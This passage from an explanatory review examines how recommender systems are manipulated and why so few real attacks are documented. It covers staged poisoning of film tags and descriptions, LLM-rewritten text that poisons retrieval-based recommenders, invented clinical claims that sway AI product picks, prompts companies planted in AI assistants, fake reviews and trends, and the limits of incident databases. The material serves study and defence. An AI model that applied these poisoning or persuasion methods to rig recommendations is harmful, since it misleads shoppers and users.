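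For a popular film, the opposite group is the rarely chosen films. The logarithm is large if the tag is much more common in that group than among popular films. The term s measures how well the tag's meaning fits the film. Suppose one tag is four times as common among rarely chosen films as among popular ones and has a fit of 0.5. Its score is 1.39 × 0.5, or 0.69. Another tag is ten times as common but has a fit of only 0.2, so its score is 2.30 × 0.2, or 0.46. The attack would use the first tag, which is also less likely to look out of place.

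When the researchers chose tags separately for each film, the attack demoted popular films but failed to promote rarely chosen ones. One measure was how often the final recommendations included a film the user had actually chosen. For popular films, this fell from 27.1% to 25.5% with one altered tag and 24.0% with five. For rarely chosen films, it fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, but this may represent very few recommendations, since the percentages match five and two successes out of 66. Drawing tags from one pool for the whole dataset backfired for popular films, raising their figure to between 36% and 41%.

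The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's text and its results table are inconsistent about whether some of these figures come from the original data or from a version with machine-written descriptions and tags. In the table's other set of results, the figure for popular films roughly halved, while rarely chosen films again did worse.

Demotion may be easier than promotion because a film can drop off a list if its text becomes a slightly worse match, while an obscure film has to overtake many others to get on. This would limit the method's commercial value, since sellers normally write their own products' descriptions, not their rivals', and so are best placed to attempt promotion, the kind of attack that failed.

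A follow-up had almost the opposite result. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) told a language model to rewrite about 10% of a film's description, adding emotional words, phrases from other films' descriptions, or both. Adding both moved rarely chosen films up from an average position of 7.0 to 4.7 in a system built on OpenAI's models. In a system with a different embedding model, the same method moved them down from 5.3 to 7.5.

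The paper describes its demotion attacks as effective too, but its results show popular films moving up in 16 of 18 comparisons. Some of the averages may come from only a few appearances, since one is exactly 1.00 and others are simple fractions. The two studies suggest that small changes to text can move an item, but that an attacker can't reliably predict the direction.

More blatant claims had stronger effects in Chu and Hou's skincare tests. When they added invented clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description and kept the products otherwise identical, the models chose that brand over the real one in 73% of trials, compared with about 4% without the claim. Warnings of limited stock raised the figure only to 12%. With the false evidence, Gemini 3 Flash chose the unknown brand 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 55%. The tests put both products in the prompt, but in practice an unknown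 brand would first have to appear in an assistant's search results.

The advantage largely disappeared when competitors made the same claims. In lists of ten products, one invented brand with such claims cut the real brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands made them, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. Invented brands that didn't make the claims while others did received no recommendations, so each company would have a reason to join in even though most would gain almost nothing.

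## What the cases share, and why so few are documented

Microsoft could count the prompts that companies had planted, but not the people who received different advice because of them. Most cases of real manipulation have a similar gap in the evidence. In this table, "staged" means that researchers carried out the manipulation themselves.

| Case | Who acted | Attempt | Changed recommendations | Effect on people | Control for change over time |
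|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson page, Amazon, 2002 | Unknown | Probable | Yes, but cause unproven | Not shown | None |
| Fake profiles and reordered playlists, stored data, 2004–2026 | Researchers | Staged | Yes, in simulation | No real users involved | Runs with and without the attack, but data rarely change |
| *Spore* ratings, Amazon, 2008 | About 2,000 customers | Yes | Average rating only | Publisher eased its limits; effect on sales unknown | None |
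| Polluted histories, YouTube and others, 2013 | Researchers | Staged | Yes | Not measured | Partial: some clean accounts |
| Fake co-visits, YouTube and others, 2017 and 2019 | Researchers | Staged | Probably | Not measured | None |
| Fake trends, Twitter in Turkey, 2015–2023 | Businesses selling trends | Yes | Yes, on a list shared by all users | About one extra tweet a minute | Good: timing of the deleted tweets |
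| Bought reviews, Amazon, 2019–2020 | Sellers and paid reviewers | Yes | Better search position, but cause uncertain | More sales | Good for sales, weaker for search |
| Fake clicks, Taobao, 2021 | Sellers and hired workers | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | None |
| Georgescu campaign, TikTok, 2024 | Disputed | Yes, but scale disputed | Not measured | Not shown | None |
| Notes planted in AI assistants, 2026 | 31 companies | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | None |

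Researchers who stage an attack know what they did and can usually see whether recommendations changed, but none of these teams measured what people then bought, watched or believed. With real manipulators, there is good evidence of the attempt and little evidence of anything else. The main exceptions are the fake trends in Turkey and the bought reviews on Amazon, where outsiders could see and record the ranking. They were also lucky that an archive had kept traces of the deleted tweets, and that Amazon purged reviews just as some sellers were recruiting reviewers.

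No case in the table shows a real manipulator changing personalised recommendations, which has been the aim of most simulations since 2004. It may well have happened on Taobao or TikTok, but only the companies have the records to check. Real manipulators also used simpler methods than researchers did. They refunded reviewers, hired people to click, hijacked accounts and tweeted nonsense. There is no sign that any of them trained a surrogate model or calculated the best filler items.

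### What incident collections count

Public collections of AI incidents are an obvious place to look for more cases, but their entry rules strongly affect what they contain.

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that an editor be able to say what happened and to whom, and that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A harmful recommendation can qualify. A near miss can too, but usually not if a built-in safeguard prevented the harm, so fake likes that TikTok blocks would not count. A low number of entries could therefore mean either that few people attack recommenders or that platforms stop thousands of attacks a day.

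The AI Incident Database files risks that haven't yet caused a known harm as "issues" instead of incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue two years after the database launched. Entries also record allegations without judging whether they are true, so an entry about a manipulated feed wouldn't establish that the feed had changed.

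For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the database when it held over 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" (disguising an input so that a model misjudges it) and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts suggest that reports of technical attacks on AI are rare, but they provide little evidence about recommenders, because a journalist writing about fake reviews would be unlikely to use either term.

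The OECD's monitor of AI incidents relies entirely on news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software selects events tagged with AI-related concepts, and language models then sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A story about bought reviews that never mentions AI might not be selected. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event, so it could count a long-running story like the Romanian election several times.

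The two collections can also classify the same finding differently. The OECD monitor labelled Microsoft's report on planted prompts an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, it would probably count as an issue, because Microsoft didn't identify anyone the prompts had harmed.

MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, along with case studies. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro, which had contributed a case study, said that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. The OECD's monitor records about as many incidents and hazards every one to three days (its methodology gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another). The difference reflects each collection's rules more than the number of attacks.

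In 2026, ATLAS gained more techniques and case studies, and a filter for each technique's maturity, according to Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE. ATLAS grades techniques as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". In the July 2026 version of MITRE ATLAS (2026), the acquisition of public datasets, which would help an attacker build a surrogate model, was only "demonstrated". ATLAS mainly sorts attacks by technique, not by the type of service they target. Microsoft, for example, matched the planted prompts to two general techniques. The number of techniques in ATLAS therefore doesn't show how often anyone attacks a recommender.

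### Attacks may be common but hidden

If attacks are common but platforms hide them, people who find a way to look should discover many. This happened with the fake trends in Turkey and the bought reviews on Amazon. Stein, Chen and Mangla, who worked at Facebook, wrote in *Facebook Immune System* that popular sites are "under attack all the time", but they were describing phishers, fraudsters and spammers, many of whom have no interest in changing recommendations.

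Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a podcast interview with the Walmart engineer Aditya Chichani, notes that companies rarely publish data on attacks and detection because the information could help attackers. A shop might also lose customers by admitting that sellers had manipulated its recommendations. Chichani's student research on detecting shilling used simulated attacks on MovieLens data.

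Most detection research has the same limitation. The survey *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in January 2026) concludes that existing defences rarely focus on real unlabelled data. A typical dataset doesn't identify which accounts are fake, so researchers add their own fakes, treat every other account as genuine and measure how many of the added accounts a detector finds. A detector can therefore score well without finding a real attack, and if the original data already contain fake accounts, its correct warnings about them are counted as mistakes.

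Some companies may not notice attacks on their own systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft reported interviews with 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other. One of the ten, a financial technology company that used machine learning to suggest products to customers, feared a repeat of 2016, when users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages. The company's fear isn't evidence that such an attack took place, and a security analyst at another organisation said that such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with ordinary phishing and malware.

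This explanation is hard to test because it can account for almost any lack of evidence. Anonymous surveys provide a better test, because the people who answer them have less reason to protect their employer. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described what the paper counted as an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five were poisoning attacks. In one, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

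Five would be a small number if technical attacks were common and companies were hiding them. But the survey covered many industries and didn't focus on recommenders, and respondents couldn't report attacks they hadn't noticed. The only check of a working recommender's records described so far, at MovieLens in 2004, found no sign of the suspected shilling. There is good evidence of widespread hidden manipulation through fake reviews, clicks and engagement, but not of many hidden, carefully designed shilling attacks.

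### Cheaper methods may work well enough

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" mainly argues that attackers who care about profit should use the simplest method that works, and turn to more elaborate ones only when it stops working. Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote the paper, come from universities and companies including Meta. The gradients in the title are calculations like those used to optimise the fake profiles described earlier.

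They tested the idea on phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's image-based detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about half of them to find 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The tricks on these pages included blurring, cropping or stretching logos and altering company names. Phishers had used some of these tricks for decades, and the researchers thought none of them was likely to have required gradients.

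The test covered only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain, so it would have missed any page whose attacker had used gradients well enough to get it classified as safe with high confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure how anyone made the pages. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

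Researchers may also measure the wrong things when they judge how difficult an attack is. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two tested its pages 320 times but took 42 days. The person who came third needed 608 tests but finished in 12 days. A criminal would probably prefer the faster attack. Studies of shilling similarly judge difficulty mainly by the number of fake accounts an attack needs. IndirectAD reduced that number, but its attacker still needed users' data, a surrogate model and someone who could build it.

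An invented example shows how this affects an attacker's choice:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost

Suppose a better ranking is worth $2,000 to a seller. Twenty bought reviews at $19.37 each cost $387. If they work half the time, the expected profit is 0.5 × 2,000 − 387, or $613. An optimised attack that costs $1,500 and always works would earn only $500. If the shop caught more bought reviews and their chance of success fell to 20%, their expected profit would drop to $13, and the optimised attack would be the better choice. The same would be true if AI agents cut the cost of the optimised attack to $300. The AGAS experiment suggests that such a cut is possible, though it was only a simulation.

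Another survey supports the view that researchers often assume too capable an attacker. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. About 72% said that outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 7% said the data were public. In most of the poisoning papers they compared with these answers, the assumed attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so few incidents partly because few systems are vulnerable.

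That argument is weaker for recommenders, because anyone with an account can usually add to the data, and many shilling experiments have used far fewer fake profiles. Shilling papers are more likely to overestimate what an attacker knows about other users' behaviour.

The methods in the table fit this explanation well, as does a comment from a participant in the 2022 survey, who had seen people try different wordings to find out what a spam filter would catch and then share what they learned. The known cases may still make attackers look less skilled than they are, because crude manipulation is easier to find. Hundreds of accounts tweeting nonsense at once are much easier to spot than a few profiles designed to resemble ordinary users.

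### Account checks may stop most attempts

A fake profile can influence a recommender only if the platform lets the account join and act, and keeps its activity in the data. Most simulations leave out these checks. If the checks work, platforms should block huge numbers of attempts, and the remaining manipulation should come mainly from real people's accounts or accounts that closely resemble them.

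Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of checks that Facebook uses against abuse. Facebook first looks for signs that software is performing the action, that the account is fake or stolen, and that the account's behaviour is abnormal, which includes fake engagement. It then examines the content itself. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may delay its response or respond differently to the same action. The description comes partly from a Meta employee and doesn't include the share of attacks that the checks stop.

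Some of the cases fit the idea that platforms have become good at spotting new fake accounts. TikTok said it had prevented or removed about 64 million fake likes in Romania in four months. Amazon sellers recruited real customers, and the Turkish businesses took over real people's Twitter accounts, as attackers would if new fake ones were likely to be caught. But real accounts have other advantages. For example, a paid reviewer with a purchase history may be more likely to convince shoppers, as well as to get past a fraud filter.

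Other cases show that checks often fail. Twitter knew about the fake trends in 2019, but the attacks were still going on in 2023. Amazon often deleted bought reviews only after the sellers' campaigns had ended. The number of blocked attempts also doesn't show how well a platform catches fakes. If TikTok stopped 64 million fake likes, that could be 99% of the total or only half, depending on whether another 650,000 or another 64 million got through.

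Of the three explanations, the low cost of simple methods best accounts for the lack of known attacks with optimised profiles. But it can't explain why the effects of fake clicks and comments are so poorly documented, since manipulators use these methods all the time. Either platforms neutralise most of this activity, or it often works and outsiders can't tell. Only the platforms' own records could show which is more common.

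### What Article 40 lets researchers request

Researchers in Europe now have a legal way to ask very large online platforms and search engines for some of those records. It is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law under which the Commission is investigating TikTok. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), the part on publicly available data has applied since 2023, but researchers who wanted unpublished data had to wait until the Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025 and an application portal opened that October. To get unpublished data, they must pass a vetting process, and their research must concern "systemic risks in the EU", as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) quotes the law.

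*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) lists detecting election interference among the possible uses. A study of the Romanian election should therefore fall within the law's purpose. A study of Twitter trends in Turkey or reviews on Amazon's American site would be harder to fit within that purpose, unless it could show a risk within the EU.

Access was still difficult in early 2026. *Puppets or partners?* cites evaluations that found platforms delaying or refusing requests even for public data. Researchers who want unpublished data have to show that their request is necessary and proportionate, which is hard without knowing what a company stores. The 2025 rules require platforms to provide an inventory of their data, but don't settle which categories they have to make available. Researchers must also justify their use of the data under the EU's privacy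 law, the GDPR. *Beyond Disinformation* points out that this takes time and can limit or slow the work.

To test whether fake engagement changed a feed, researchers would need to know which accounts engaged with each video or product and when, including accounts the platform has since deleted. They would also need the platform's evidence that particular accounts were fake, and a record of what the recommender showed to whom. Article 40 covers unpublished data, so it could include these records, but it doesn't guarantee access to them. *Puppets or partners?* argues for a mandatory minimum that explicitly includes data on coordination between accounts.

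Even complete logs wouldn't show what the recommender would have done without the fake accounts. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the model. Article 40 gives them access to data, but not to a working copy of the recommender, and a platform that retrains its model every day may not have kept the version they need.
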